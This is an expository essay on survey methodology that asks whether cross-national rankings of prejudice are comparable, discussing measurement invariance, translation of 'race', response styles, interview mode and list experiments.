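It is harder to say how often this happens in real surveys. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) point to earlier research on answering habits, two simulations and the World Values Survey's choice index, which covers acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They conclude that the expected correlations can appear in biased data, but they agree with Welzel and colleagues that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead.

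The same dispute started again in psychology in 2025. In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) note that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness when institutions select individuals, as in high-stakes exams. They consider its assumptions mostly irrelevant to comparing societies. Their example is the General System Justification Scale, which measures how far people see their society as fair and legitimate. The scale fails the invariance criteria, but they use its links to other variables to show that differences between groups are still meaningful.

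A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, examines their case with a simulation designed to resemble their data. Unequal intercepts generally made country-level correlations weaker and less stable. They inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the attitude and suppressed them when it ran the other way. So a strong correlation is some evidence that a scale is valid, since most kinds of bias would weaken it, but it is poor evidence against bias that varies with the outside variable. This makes wealth an awkward choice of outside variable, because rich and poor countries also differ in many other ways, including schooling and experience of surveys.

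### Choosing what the common scale is

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt cites as strong critics of the standard view, reject the first premise altogether. They argue that researchers have to define the gap between two countries before estimating it, and that the data don't determine a single definition.

The three-item example from the discussion of testing shows why. B minus A was +0.2 on item 1 and −0.2 on items 2 and 3. That makes six country averages, three for each country. To explain them, the model has two country attitudes, three item intercepts and six deviations, one for each item in each country. With eleven unknowns and six known numbers, the analyst has to add a rule:

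- If most deviations are zero, the gap in attitude is −0.2 and item 1 is the odd one out. Partial invariance and alignment work roughly this way.
- If the deviations balance out across items, the gap is −0.07, the plain average.

Both rules fit the data equally well, and in a real survey nobody knows whether item 1 is at fault. It might ask about jobs, and people in B might resent immigrants mostly as competitors for work. In that case B's higher score on the item reflects real prejudice, and an analyst who drops the item understates that prejudice.

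Robitzsch and Lüdtke have another objection to partial invariance when there are many countries. Because the analyst frees different items in different countries, the comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different items than the comparison of Poland with Austria. They would rather keep the same items for every country and accept that the model fits imperfectly.

Other statisticians explicitly rely on the first rule. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) presents a method for ranking countries on international school tests even when some questions are biased. It assumes that most questions are unbiased in most countries, because without some such assumption the model has no unique solution. The assumption is reasonable for a long test that specialists have checked question by question, but much less so for three survey questions about immigrants.

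Simulations can't settle the matter either. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) generated answers to eight items, shifted four of them by up to 0.5 for one group, and left the other four unchanged. Partial invariance recovered the true difference between the groups best, while simple averages were badly off when the shifts were moderate or large. But the simulation built in what partial invariance assumes, as did the one for the ageism scales, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke make this complaint about simulations in general. In their experience of long school tests, deviations are usually spread fairly evenly around zero, which would favour the second rule.

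A failed invariance test doesn't make comparison impossible, but every comparison depends on a choice of rule that can't be settled from the data. If several reasonable rules put two countries in the same order, the ambiguity hardly matters for that pair. If the order depends on the rule, reporting only one order overstates what the surveys show.

Neither rule removes a bias that all the items share, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that invariance tests usually miss it. They still want researchers to show by other means that the items are equivalent, for instance in translation.

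### Asking how large the bias is

A more practical approach weakens the first premise, requiring only that the intercepts be close enough that the differences don't change the conclusion. Bratt tested this on trust, using all the European Social Survey's data from 2002 to 2024, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. The scales failed the exact test of equal intercepts across countries. But in each survey round, simple country averages correlated with scores from alignment, a method that adjusts for the intercept differences, at 0.994 or more for trust in other people and 0.983 or more for trust in politics. So the unequal intercepts made little practical difference to the overall picture.

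The choice between simple averages and adjusted scores did affect how certain the results looked. In the latest round, the overlap between countries' 95% intervals for political trust was 5.5% with simple averages and 10.1% with adjusted scores. Simple averages therefore make some countries look clearly different when they may not be. The two kinds of score also agreed less closely in some cases. When Bratt followed political trust over time within Belgium, they correlated at only 0.79.

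A bigger limitation is that both kinds of score come from the same answers, so they share any bias common to all the items. In the pandemic round, reported trust dropped in the countries that surveyed people without interviewers, and it recovered afterwards. Yet alignment found that only 6.9% of the parameters for trust in other people were unequal in that round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. A researcher who relied on the agreement between the two scores would have had no warning of the problem.

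The practical approach also needs a numerical estimate of the bias, which papers often omit. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey of support for military uses of AI, requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.015, more than the usual limit of 0.01. The paper still reports the country averages but describes them as approximate. That is honest, but it leaves readers to guess whether a gap of half a point is safe to interpret. In the invented example, P and T differ by 0.4 on the average answer, so the question is whether their intercepts could plausibly differ by that much.

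### What would decide between the two sides

The two sides disagree less about statistics than the tone of the exchange suggests. Aleman and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that researchers also ask respondents what they understood by the items. *The mismeasure of comparability* argues, like Kusano and colleagues, that researchers should stop using invariance as a gatekeeper. The two sides still disagree about how to treat an unexplained difference in intercepts. Defenders of testing count it as bias unless someone shows that it is harmless, while Welzel and Kusano's side will accept it if the scale relates to other variables as theory predicts.

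Responses to a statement worded the other way round, for example, would help separate real attitudes from answering habits. If a habit of agreeing causes the pattern in the table, people in P should agree more than people in T with a friendly statement about immigrants as well as with a hostile one. If prejudice really falls with wealth, people in P should agree less with the friendly one. More correlations with wealth won't settle this, because both explanations can predict lower scores in richer countries.

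Comparing surveys can also help, though it detects differences in question wording better than differences in how people tend to answer. Most countries in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* appear in more than one survey programme, and the programmes' results differ. Some of the difference must come from the questions or the fieldwork, since the countries are the same. Even if the results had matched, a national habit of agreeing with survey statements could have biased them all.

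The neighbour question has no friendly version, but it does list several groups. In a country where people are reluctant to name anyone, few would name drug addicts. In Bangladesh in 2002, once the codes are corrected, 98% named drug addicts and 28% named people of a different race. A general reluctance to name groups therefore cannot explain the lower figure for race, although a specific reluctance to admit to racial prejudice still could.

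## How translation and wording change the question

Most people who answer the neighbour question hear it in translation, which can change the question in three ways. The translator can get a word wrong. The translation can be correct, but people may use the word for something else in everyday speech. Or the society may not sort people by race at all, so no translation would convey the idea. Published tables hide these differences because they use the same English label, "people of a different race", for every country.

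### Wrong words, other meanings and missing concepts

The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys describe how one country's team mistranslated "wealthy" as "healthy" and other countries copied it. Copied errors are harder to find because the countries that share them agree with one another. A similar mistake in the neighbour question would be to translate "race" with a word that means nationality. Jordanians would then be saying whether they minded living next to Egyptians or Syrians, and the table would show their answers as racial prejudice.

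Even a correct translation can change the question. Hindi has several words for race, including *nasl*, which also means a breed of animal, and *jati*, which usually means caste. A translator could defend either, but most Indians who heard *jati* would probably think of neighbours from another caste. Objecting to those neighbours would still be prejudice, and India's 43.5% might even be a fair measure of it, but it would be a different prejudice from the one British or American respondents had in mind.

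When a word is vague, people tend to take it to mean whatever division matters most locally. Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay as a Muslim, so for many Malaysians a neighbour of another race also has another religion. That may be why Malaysians who objected to one usually objected to the other. Rwandans asked about "race" might think of Hutu and Tutsi, whom English speakers would call ethnic groups. In Hong Kong most immigrants come from mainland China, so "immigrants" and "a different race" probably bring different people to mind, whereas in Britain the two overlap more.

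People who don't sort their neighbours by race have no definite group to object to. They may guess what the interviewer means, or pass over the entry and so count as tolerant, as undecided Bangladeshis probably did in 2002. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2006, Wave 5* (2021) records 871 Indians who picked "people of a different race", 1,130 who did not, and none as "don't know". Indians had been much readier to say they didn't know on other topics. In an earlier round, 34% of them, and 45% of the women, gave that answer when asked whether environmental problems could be solved without international agreements, according to the World Values Survey's *WV3_Results* (2018). Some Indians probably found the race entry unclear, but picking from a list gave them no natural moment to say so.

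A taboo word causes a different problem because people know the concept but avoid the term. German *Rasse* recalls Nazi racial laws, and in everyday speech it mostly refers to dog breeds. A German respondent may decline to name "people of another *Rasse*" as unwanted neighbours because the phrase sounds racist, regardless of how he feels about them.

### What German and Indian interviewers asked

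The polling institute forsa avoided the word when it ran the German part of the survey. Its field questionnaire, *World Values Survey 1997* (1997), lists ten groups in the same order as the English list for the 1990s in the World Database of Happiness's *Study Veenhoven (2007f)*, but several entries differ in meaning.

| English list | German questionnaire | Literal meaning of the German |
|---|---|---|
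| People of a different race | Personen mit anderer Hautfarbe | People with a different skin colour |
| Heavy drinkers | Alkoholiker | Alcoholics |
| Emotionally unstable people | Psychisch Kranke | Mentally ill people |
| Immigrants/foreign workers | Zuwanderer/Gastarbeiter | Immigrants/guest workers |

Skin colour is narrower than race. A German who disliked living near Turks could object to "Muslims" or "guest workers", the West German term for workers recruited from Turkey, Italy and elsewhere after the war, and might well not object to people of a different skin colour. The German figure could therefore be lower than a broader word would have produced. It could also be higher, if the word *Rasse* would have put people off answering. To find out, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of one German sample.

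Answers also depend on which other groups are on the list. People who object to Muslims can say so directly if "Muslims" is listed, but otherwise some may pick race or immigrants instead. The lists from the 1990s in the World Database of Happiness varied a good deal. Some had Muslims, some had Jews or people of a different religion, and one set had blacks, whites, "Coloureds" and Indians, which are South Africa's categories. The database uses the average number of unwanted groups as a measure of a country's tolerance, although people can object to more groups when the list has more that they might dislike.

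The Indian team added Muslims to its neighbour list in the 1990s. It also added "people from other states" to a question about the groups that people liked least. These additions suggest that the team saw religion and region as important dividing lines in India. The survey's technical record lists one questionnaire language, "Hindu", for a national sample of 2,040 people, but many Indians don't speak Hindi. Either interviewers translated as they went along, or the survey mostly reached Hindi speakers, or the record is incomplete.

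Pew Research Center's *Survey of Religion and Social Life* (2021) lists 17 interview languages for India. A survey in that many languages needs 17 translations of "race" to produce one national figure, and wording could explain a difference between Tamil and Punjabi speakers as easily as one between India and Germany. IHSN's entry for the 2006 Indian survey gives the question only in English, so researchers who rely on it can't check any of the Indian wordings.

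Some pollsters name specific groups instead of using an abstract word like "race". For *Antisemitic Prejudices in Europe*, Kovács and Fischer (2021) surveyed 16 EU countries and asked about 12 ethnic and religious groups one at a time. One question was whether people would agree to a Jew moving into their neighbourhood. "A Jew" leaves less to interpret than "a different race". But the answers also depend on how much people know about each group, and an average over the 12 groups is comparable across countries only to the extent that the choice of groups is.

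French official statistics don't classify people by race. When the pollster Ifop (2026) surveyed 14,025 residents of France for the anti-racism organisation LICRA, it grouped them by how other people perceive them and put "white" in quotation marks. This grouping suits a survey about experiences of racism, which depend on how others see a person. It would be harder to use for the neighbour question, where respondents are the ones perceiving others.

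### How good surveys translate

Many survey methodologists recommend that a team translate the questionnaire, in five steps:

1. Two or more translators each produce a version without seeing the other's.
2. The translators and a reviewer who knows survey design compare the versions.
3. An adjudicator settles the remaining disagreements.
4. Interviewers try the result on a small number of people.
5. The team documents what it decided and why.

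When two translators work separately, their disagreements show where the problems are. If one German translator writes *Rasse* ("race") and the other writes *Hautfarbe* ("skin colour"), the team has to discuss what the question is supposed to measure. A single translator might never notice the choice. If the team documents its decision, an analyst who sees an odd German figure years later can find out that the question was about skin colour.

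The people who write the original questionnaire can help translators by adding notes. The European Social Survey's *ESS1 source main questionnaire* (2023) has notes for translators on ambiguous wording. The ISSP, a programme of yearly surveys in dozens of countries, puts translation notes in angle brackets and uses square brackets for anything that each country should adapt, such as its own name. For its 2008 round, the European Values Study used a translation system that Gallup Europe had built for it.

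Back-translation is an older check, in which one person translates the question into, say, German, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back into English. If the two English versions match, the translation passes. This would catch "healthy" for "wealthy". It would not catch a word whose everyday meaning is different in German, because it compares only the English versions and respondents hear the German one. *Menschen einer anderen Rasse*, for example, comes back as "people of a different race" and passes. The check would also flag forsa's wording, which comes back as "people with a different skin colour", although forsa may have had good reasons for it.

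Team translation can deal with these cases, but it depends on the translators' sense of what ordinary people will understand, and pretests are often tiny. In *Comparative Survey Analysis*, a journal issue edited by Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig (2018), the survey researcher Diana Zavala-Rojas describes a simplified version of team translation that she used on a limited budget. Two translators and an adjudicator worked on each of four languages, and at least one person per language tried out the questions. Suppose that a quarter of a population takes "race" to mean religion. A pretest with one person has a 75% chance of missing that reading. With ten people, the chance falls to about 6% (0.75¹⁰).

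Behr and colleagues (2016) argue in *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* that researchers need to build comparability into a survey's design and translation and then check for it in the data. If a society lacks the concept behind a question, neither step can supply it, and a translator can only tell the survey's designers that the question won't work.

### Whether the interview language changes the answers

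Even a good translation might affect answers, because language carries associations. Researchers can test this with bilingual people, who can answer in either language. Zavala-Rojas reviews earlier research, mostly on Chinese–English and Spanish–English bilinguals, which often found that language shifted answers about identity and cultural values. In one study, Russian–English bilinguals remembered more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when the interview was in Russian. Questions about physical and mental health showed no such effect.

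Most of these studies compared average scores without checking that the questions worked in the same way in both languages. Zavala-Rojas checked this using an online panel of immigrants and their children in the Netherlands, with questions on politics much like those of the European Social Survey. Of 308 bilingual people invited, 255 completed the questionnaire. They answered the political questions in Dutch, filled in an unrelated questionnaire, and then answered the political questions again in English (104 people), Turkish (55), German (35), Papiamento (31) or Arabic (30). All the answers were on an 11-point scale.

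The loadings and intercepts were equal across the two languages. She then compared the attitudes themselves.

| Attitude | Correlation between the two languages |
|---|---|
| Trust in parliament, parties and police | 0.78 |
| Need for change in these institutions | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with the economy, government and democracy | 0.79 |
| Need for change in these three areas | 0.71 |

If language made no difference and nobody changed their mind, the correlations between the two versions would be 1, because the model removes random error in individual answers. A correlation of 0.78 means that the versions share about 61% of their variation. But the averages differed little. Satisfaction, for example, averaged 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language, a gap of 0.26, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation judging by the published standard errors. Zavala-Rojas had decided beforehand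 that only gaps of at least 0.55 would matter.

Some people gave higher answers in their other language and some gave lower ones, but the changes mostly cancelled out. This is fairly good news for country rankings, which depend on averages. But everyone answered in Dutch first, so the effect of language can't be separated from any effect of order. No group answered in Dutch both times, so nobody knows how far below 1 the correlations would have been without a change of language. The groups were also so small that the five languages had to be analysed together. If answering in Turkish raised reported satisfaction and answering in German lowered it, the pooled average would hide both effects, which are the differences that matter when comparing Turkey with Germany.

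Trust in parliament is also a different topic from prejudice. According to Zavala-Rojas, the survey researcher Emilia Peytcheva argues that language effects are most likely when the language reminds people which answers are acceptable. On that view, a question about neighbours of another race is more likely to show an effect than a question about the police.

A stronger design would assign each bilingual person to one language at random and ask the question once. The two groups would differ only by chance and by the language of the interview, and nobody could be influenced by their own earlier answers. But this design needs many people. If about 30% object to a group as neighbours, it would take around 1,300 bilinguals interviewed in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Zavala-Rojas's within-person design needs far fewer people, which is a good reason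 to use it for small language groups.

In the same journal issue, Dagmar Krebs and Yaacov Bachner tested whether the order of the answers on a scale affects Germans and Israelis differently, since German reads from left to right and Hebrew from right to left. They gave different versions of the scale to random groups of students in both countries. The order affected the answers by much the same amount in both, so it should do little harm to a comparison between the two.

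All bilingual experiments have a limit that larger samples would not remove. A Turkish speaker in Rotterdam knows Dutch society and Dutch arguments about race whichever language she answers in. An experiment with her can show how switching to Turkish affects her answers, but not what the question means to someone who has only ever lived in Ankara.

### Who "Europeans" and "immigrants" are

Words that translate easily can also be vague. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, studied answers to the 2017 European Values Study from 36,261 people in 22 EU countries, including Britain. Interviewers had asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were about the living conditions of nine groups. Concern for three of these groups (Europeans, immigrants and all humans all over the world) made up "global solidarity".

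The loadings were equal enough across countries, but the intercepts were not. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI from 0.965 to 0.896. The largest discrepancy was in Britain, where concern for Europeans was about 0.6 points lower than Britons' other answers implied, while concern for all humans was about 0.5 points higher. One likely reason is that many Britons use "Europeans" to mean people across the Channel, not themselves. Concern for immigrants was about 0.4 points higher than expected in Sweden and about 0.4 points lower in Estonia and the Czech Republic.

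Lomazzi and colleagues then looked for country characteristics associated with these discrepancies. Almost no discrepancy remained for the item on all humans once their model accounted for differences in overall solidarity. For the other two items, countries with the same overall solidarity still typically differed by about 0.19 points. Concern for Europeans was higher than expected in countries where people felt close to Europe and where many residents had moved from elsewhere in the EU. Concern for immigrants was lower than expected where people valued tradition and the cohesion of their own group more.

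The researchers take this as a sign that people read the words differently, with "immigrants" meaning asylum seekers in one place and foreign workers in another. Their results only partly support that. If the local mix of immigrants shaped the meaning of the word, the number of asylum seekers or EU migrants in a country should have helped predict its answers about immigrants, but neither clearly did. The study also covered only 22 countries, which makes modest effects hard to detect or rule out.

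A simpler explanation is that people in tradition-minded countries may understand "immigrants" in the same way as everyone else but care less about them. The model can't distinguish this from a difference in understanding, because it measures general solidarity and treats anything specific to immigrants as a difference in the item. That is a nuisance in a study of solidarity, but a study of prejudice would need to measure this specific coldness towards immigrants.

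### Asking people what they had in mind

The most direct way to find out what people understood is to ask them. Cognitive interviews do this with one person at a time and allow follow-up questions, but they rarely involve more than a few dozen people. Web probing does something similar inside an online survey. After someone answers the item on immigrants, the next screen might ask them to type which kinds of immigrants they were thinking of. Web probing can reach hundreds of people in each country, but some will type nothing useful, and coders have to sort replies in several languages into the same categories, which brings back the problem of translation.

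Lomazzi and colleagues recommend both methods as the next step, because their data don't record what respondents had in mind. An invented example shows what probing could add to the neighbour question. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two countries object to neighbours of a different race. In country A, 80% of the objectors say they were thinking of skin colour. In country B only 30% do, and the rest were thinking of caste or religion. Then 24% of people in A object on grounds of skin colour, but only 9% in B, although the published table shows the same figure for both countries.

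The 9% is a minimum, because people in B who were thinking of caste might also object to a neighbour with a different skin colour, and nobody asked them. Probing can therefore show that respondents in two countries answered different questions, but not how those in one country would have answered the other's question. To find that out, researchers have to write a more specific question and run the survey again.

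Probes also rely on people reporting their thoughts honestly. A respondent who didn't select "people of a different race" because he didn't want to look racist is unlikely to admit that when the probe asks about his answer.

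## Candour and answering habits

Two equally prejudiced populations can understand a question in the same way and still answer it differently. Some people give the answer that others approve of, some agree with whatever they hear, some favour one part of the scale, and some guess about a group they have never met. Such a habit does little harm to a ranking unless it is more common in some countries than in others, in which case it adds to the comparability error.

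### Giving the approved answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that one's society approves of. It lowers a country's prejudice score where people lose friends or jobs for open racism, and raises it where hostility is respectable, because some people who don't mind foreigners will say that they do.

The size of the bias depends on the setting. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people change their answers only if they have someone in mind whose opinion matters to them, believe that this person could learn or guess the answer, think the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving another one. All four conditions can differ between countries.

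Candour can also differ between groups within a country. Earlier studies suggested that the Japanese see negative views of immigrants as desirable, but those studies used people who had signed up with a survey company. *Social Norms on Prejudice toward Immigrants* (Nagayoshi, 2025) used nationally representative data and found that people expressed less prejudice to an interviewer than in a mail survey. The difference appeared among people with higher education and centrists, but not among people without higher education or on the political right. If this holds elsewhere, a country with more graduates will look more tolerant in interviews than it is.

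### Agreeing with any statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It raises a country's prejudice score if the statements are hostile and lowers it if they are friendly. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak, in *Acquiescence response styles*, studied almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and traced 15% of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism. Even a share of this size can matter when comparing countries, because national differences, unlike most individual ones, don't average out within a country's sample.

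Suppose a survey puts ten hostile statements about a minority to people in two countries, C and D. In both, 20% of people believe six of the statements and the other 80% believe only one. People in C agree with exactly the statements they believe. People in D also agree, out of habit, with one in four of the statements they don't believe. The survey counts anyone who agrees with at least five statements as prejudiced.

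| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with hostile statements | 20% | 40% |
| People who agree with at least five of ten | 20% | 33% |

D looks far more prejudiced, although its people hold the same beliefs. The second row comes from the 80% who believe one statement. In D, each of them has about a 17% chance of agreeing out of habit with at least four of the other nine, which adds 13 points to the true 20%.

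The usual remedy for respondents' tendency to agree with statements is to reverse half of the items, so that agreement signals prejudice on some and tolerance on others. Allington, Hirsh and Katz did this for antisemitism in *The Generalised Antisemitism (GeAs) Scale*. One of their items states that Jewish people are just as loyal to the country as others, and another that Jewish people chase money more than others do. Their review of older scales found none with equal numbers of each kind, and the ADL's index has no reversed items. They add that respondents may take a one-sided questionnaire as a sign of what the researcher thinks, which can bias answers further.

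If the survey in the example added a friendly opposite to each hostile statement, people in C would reject 20% of the friendly statements and people in D would reject 15%. Averaging these rates with the rates of agreement with the hostile statements gives 20% for C and 27.5% for D. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.5 but doesn't close, because most people already believe the friendly statements, so the habit of agreeing changes fewer answers to them. The habit's effects would cancel exactly only if it shifted both kinds of answer by the same amount.

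Reversed items don't correct for social desirability bias. Someone who wants to appear tolerant will reject the hostile statements and accept the friendly ones, so both halves of the scale will understate their prejudice. Allington and colleagues tested their scale only in Britain, so their results don't show whether it works equally well elsewhere.

### Using the ends or the middle of the scale

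Some people choose "strongly agree" where others with the same view choose "agree". This habit pushes a country's average away from the middle of the scale, in whichever direction it already leans. For example, in two countries, 40% of people might lean towards a hostile statement and 60% against it. On a five-point scale where 5 means "strongly agree", the first country averages 2.8 if its people choose only 2 and 4. The second averages 2.6 if its people choose only 1 and 5, so it looks more tolerant. But if the ranking uses the share who "strongly agree", the first country scores 0% and the second 40%, so the second looks less tolerant.

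Psychologists have found that Japanese and Chinese students choose the midpoint more often than American students do. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* (2016), which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, treats both extreme answering and acquiescence as serious threats to cross-cultural comparison. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree" removes some of the problem, but it does not correct for people who choose the midpoint.

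A more ambitious remedy is to use anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people who are described the same way in every country. One vignette might describe Anna, who would accept an immigrant as a neighbour but not as a son-in-law, and ask how hostile she is on a scale from 1 to 5. If people in one country typically give Anna a 2 and people in another give her a 4, then someone who gives himself a 3 is more hostile than Anna in the first country and less hostile in the second.

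The political scientist Gary King and colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a study of how much say people feel they have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers used the vignettes to adjust for how people in each country used the scale.

The vignette method assumes that people everywhere understand the vignettes alike, and that they rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the fictional people. The second assumption is doubtful for prejudice. A man who hides his dislike of immigrants has no reason to be lenient about the fictional people, so his ratings of them would show his standards accurately but would not correct his false answer about himself.

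### Guessing about a group one has never met

The Hungarian pollster Tárki invented a people called the Piresians to see what respondents would say about them. In one of its surveys, 10% of Hungarians would have given asylum to everyone and 51% wanted to decide case by case. Daily News Hungary's *Survey* reports how this 51% answered questions about particular groups.

| Group | Share of the "case by case" respondents who would reject it |
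|---|---|
| Piresians (invented) | 60% |
| Chinese | 67% |
| Romanians | 70% |
| Arabs | 78% |

The remaining 39% presumably rejected all asylum seekers, so about 70% of Hungarians would have turned away Piresians, a people who don't exist. The figure for the Chinese was only seven points higher, so those answers may have had little to do with the Chinese. Refusing an unknown people is still hostility towards foreigners, but such answers are a poor basis for ranking countries by their attitude to one particular group.

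People who skip an unfamiliar group on a list count as tolerant, which can lower a country's prejudice score, while people who answer at random can raise it. On an index that counts people who agree with at least 6 of 11 statements, someone who tosses a coin for each statement has exactly a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. If a fifth of the population answers this way and 10% of the other, informed people reach the threshold, the index shows 18%.

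There is little evidence on how guessing differs between countries. The Hungarian figure for Piresians had been 68% in 2007, so it can change within one country, and people in some countries are more willing than people elsewhere to say they don't know. Pollsters can reduce guessing by asking whether respondents have heard of the group and by offering "don't know" as an answer.

### Interviewers, telephones and screens

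An interviewer's presence affects candour, so a country's score depends partly on how the survey is conducted. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two countries object to neighbours of another race, but a fifth of the objectors won't say so to an interviewer. If both countries use interviewers, both score 24%. If one switches to an online questionnaire and all its objectors answer candidly, it scores 30% and appears six points more prejudiced. That gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce in surveys of 1,500 people.

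The European Social Survey's pandemic round mixed face-to-face interviews with self-completed forms. The method affects how people answer and also who takes part, because people who answer the door to an interviewer differ from those who return a form by post. An analyst with only the published figures can't separate these two effects from a real difference in attitude.

Mode effects are not universal. *No magic bullet*, a study of anti-immigrant feeling in southern Spain, found that people expressed no less hostility by telephone than online, though the researchers had expected less. An adjustment worked out in Japan might therefore be wrong for Spain. It is safer to assign a random half of the sample in every country to each mode and measure the effect separately for each country.

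### Correcting for measurement error

Another remedy is to estimate how much error a question format produces and remove it statistically. In *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing*, Pirralha and Weber (2020) tried this on 2006 data from 19 countries, measuring "perceived ethnic threat" with the same three European Social Survey items that Nickel and Weber analysed.

Part of the error in an answer is a reaction to the method, such as the length of the scale. If people react the same way to every scale from 0 to 10, their answers to different items will resemble one another more than their opinions do, and in a factor model that may look like a difference in the attitude's structure. Pirralha and Weber estimated these errors with the Survey Quality Predictor, software that predicts them from experiments on 3,726 questions. They then ran the invariance tests with and without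 correcting for them.

Without the correction, the answers on culture and on the country as a place to live were too closely related in France, Denmark and Estonia, so Pirralha and Weber excluded these countries. The other 16 passed the tests for equal loadings and intercepts. With the correction, the excess correlations disappeared and all 19 countries reached at least partial invariance.

The correction raised the number of permissible pairs of countries from 120 to 163 out of 171, but Austria, Sweden and Finland, which had passed in full before, now passed only in part. Pirralha and Weber advise against comparing France or Finland with Denmark, Estonia, Austria or Sweden, although the uncorrected test had allowed a comparison of Finland and Sweden. The correction also moved Slovenia from third lowest to fifth lowest, and the Netherlands from tenth to eighth.

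The software covers only European countries and languages, and its predictions are imperfect. Pirralha and Weber also looked only for intercept differences of about 0.6 points or more on the 11-point scale, which is enough to reorder countries with similar averages. More fundamentally, their model sets the average reaction to the method at zero in every country, so it can't correct for a whole nation's tendency to agree or to hide its views, though it can correct for habits that make one respondent's answers resemble each other.

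### List experiments

A list experiment hides individual answers. Researchers split the sample at random, then show one half a list of harmless or mildly controversial items and the other half the same list plus the sensitive item. People say only how many items apply to them, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share to whom the sensitive item applies.

Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. Some saw a short list of labour unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the others saw the same list with immigrants added. The averages were 2.18 and 2.31, so about 12% felt antipathy towards immigrants. When asked directly, 16% of the short-list group admitted it.

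A method designed to uncover hidden prejudice had found less of it, apparently because of how left-wing respondents answered. Their average count was lower on the long list than on the short one, which implies that an impossible minus 11% of them disliked immigrants. Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents lowered their count to distance themselves from the added item. Someone who dislikes only gamblers and drug dealers should answer "two" on either list, but may say "one" when immigrants are added so that nobody could think he meant them. Replacing the minus 11% with the 5% of left-wing respondents who admitted antipathy directly raises the estimate for the whole sample from 12% to about 20%.

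The result for left-wing respondents was significant only at the 90% level, and list experiments are generally noisy. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, a direct question has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a list experiment 4.1. The list experiment's variance is about 14 times that of the direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to be as precise. With a sample of 1,000, a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth only if the bias in direct answers exceeds 5.6 points. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on one of them, cuts the variance by about half.

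Blair and colleagues also pooled the results of 264 list experiments. Their estimates below are the direct answer minus the list estimate, so a negative figure means that people under-reported when asked directly. The figures include corrections from *Errata*, a note on errors in the published text.

| Topic | Studies | Average difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
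| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice over sexual orientation, where researchers expected under-reporting | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes, where researchers expected over-reporting | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |

List experiments detected misreporting about vote buying and dictators but almost none about prejudice, which surprised Blair and colleagues. Perhaps people are mostly candid about the prejudices these studies asked about, or perhaps list experiments fail on this topic, as they seem to have done among left-wing Spaniards. Other reviews leave the question open. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) found that lists raised the reported share by 8.9 points on average across all kinds of sensitive topic. The effect also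 differed between individualist and collectivist cultures, which is some evidence that candour varies between countries.

### Whether tolerant countries just hide their prejudice better

A common objection to rankings is that people in countries such as Britain are no less prejudiced than others, only better at hiding it. The best support comes from Mathew Creighton's list experiments, which let people answer anonymously, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland and Norway. Reviewing Creighton's book in *Masked Xenophobia and Why We Should Be Skeptical of Survey Data*, Díez Medrano reports that hostility to immigrants was more common in these countries than direct answers suggest. Highly educated people were about as hostile as everyone else when they answered anonymously. In Britain, open opposition to immigrants from Muslim countries rose around the time of Brexit while hidden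 opposition fell, so even a trend in direct answers can show the wrong direction of change.

German evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Wolter (2019), in *A New Version of the Item Count Technique for Asking Sensitive Questions*, found that up to three times as many people expressed hostility to refugees when they could hide their answers, though the difference was significant for only one of the four items.

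These results show that some people in rich democracies hide their prejudice. But this would change the rankings only if people in low-scoring countries hid more than people in high-scoring ones, and by enough to close the gap. On Fisher's map, 51.4% of Jordanians and under 5% of Britons objected to neighbours of another race. If Jordanians hid nothing, Britons would have to hide about 47 points of prejudice for the two countries to be equal. Blair and colleagues think their data rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most topics, and their model predicts that most new studies of racial prejudice will find no more than about 5 points of under-reporting. Under-reporting of that size could easily reorder countries a few points apart, but not Britain and Jordan.

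If list experiments also miss some prejudice, the true amount of hiding could be larger. Creighton's five countries are all wealthy Western democracies, so his results don't show how much prejudice Jordanians or Indians hide. The gap stays about the same if they hide as much as Britons do, and widens if they hide more.

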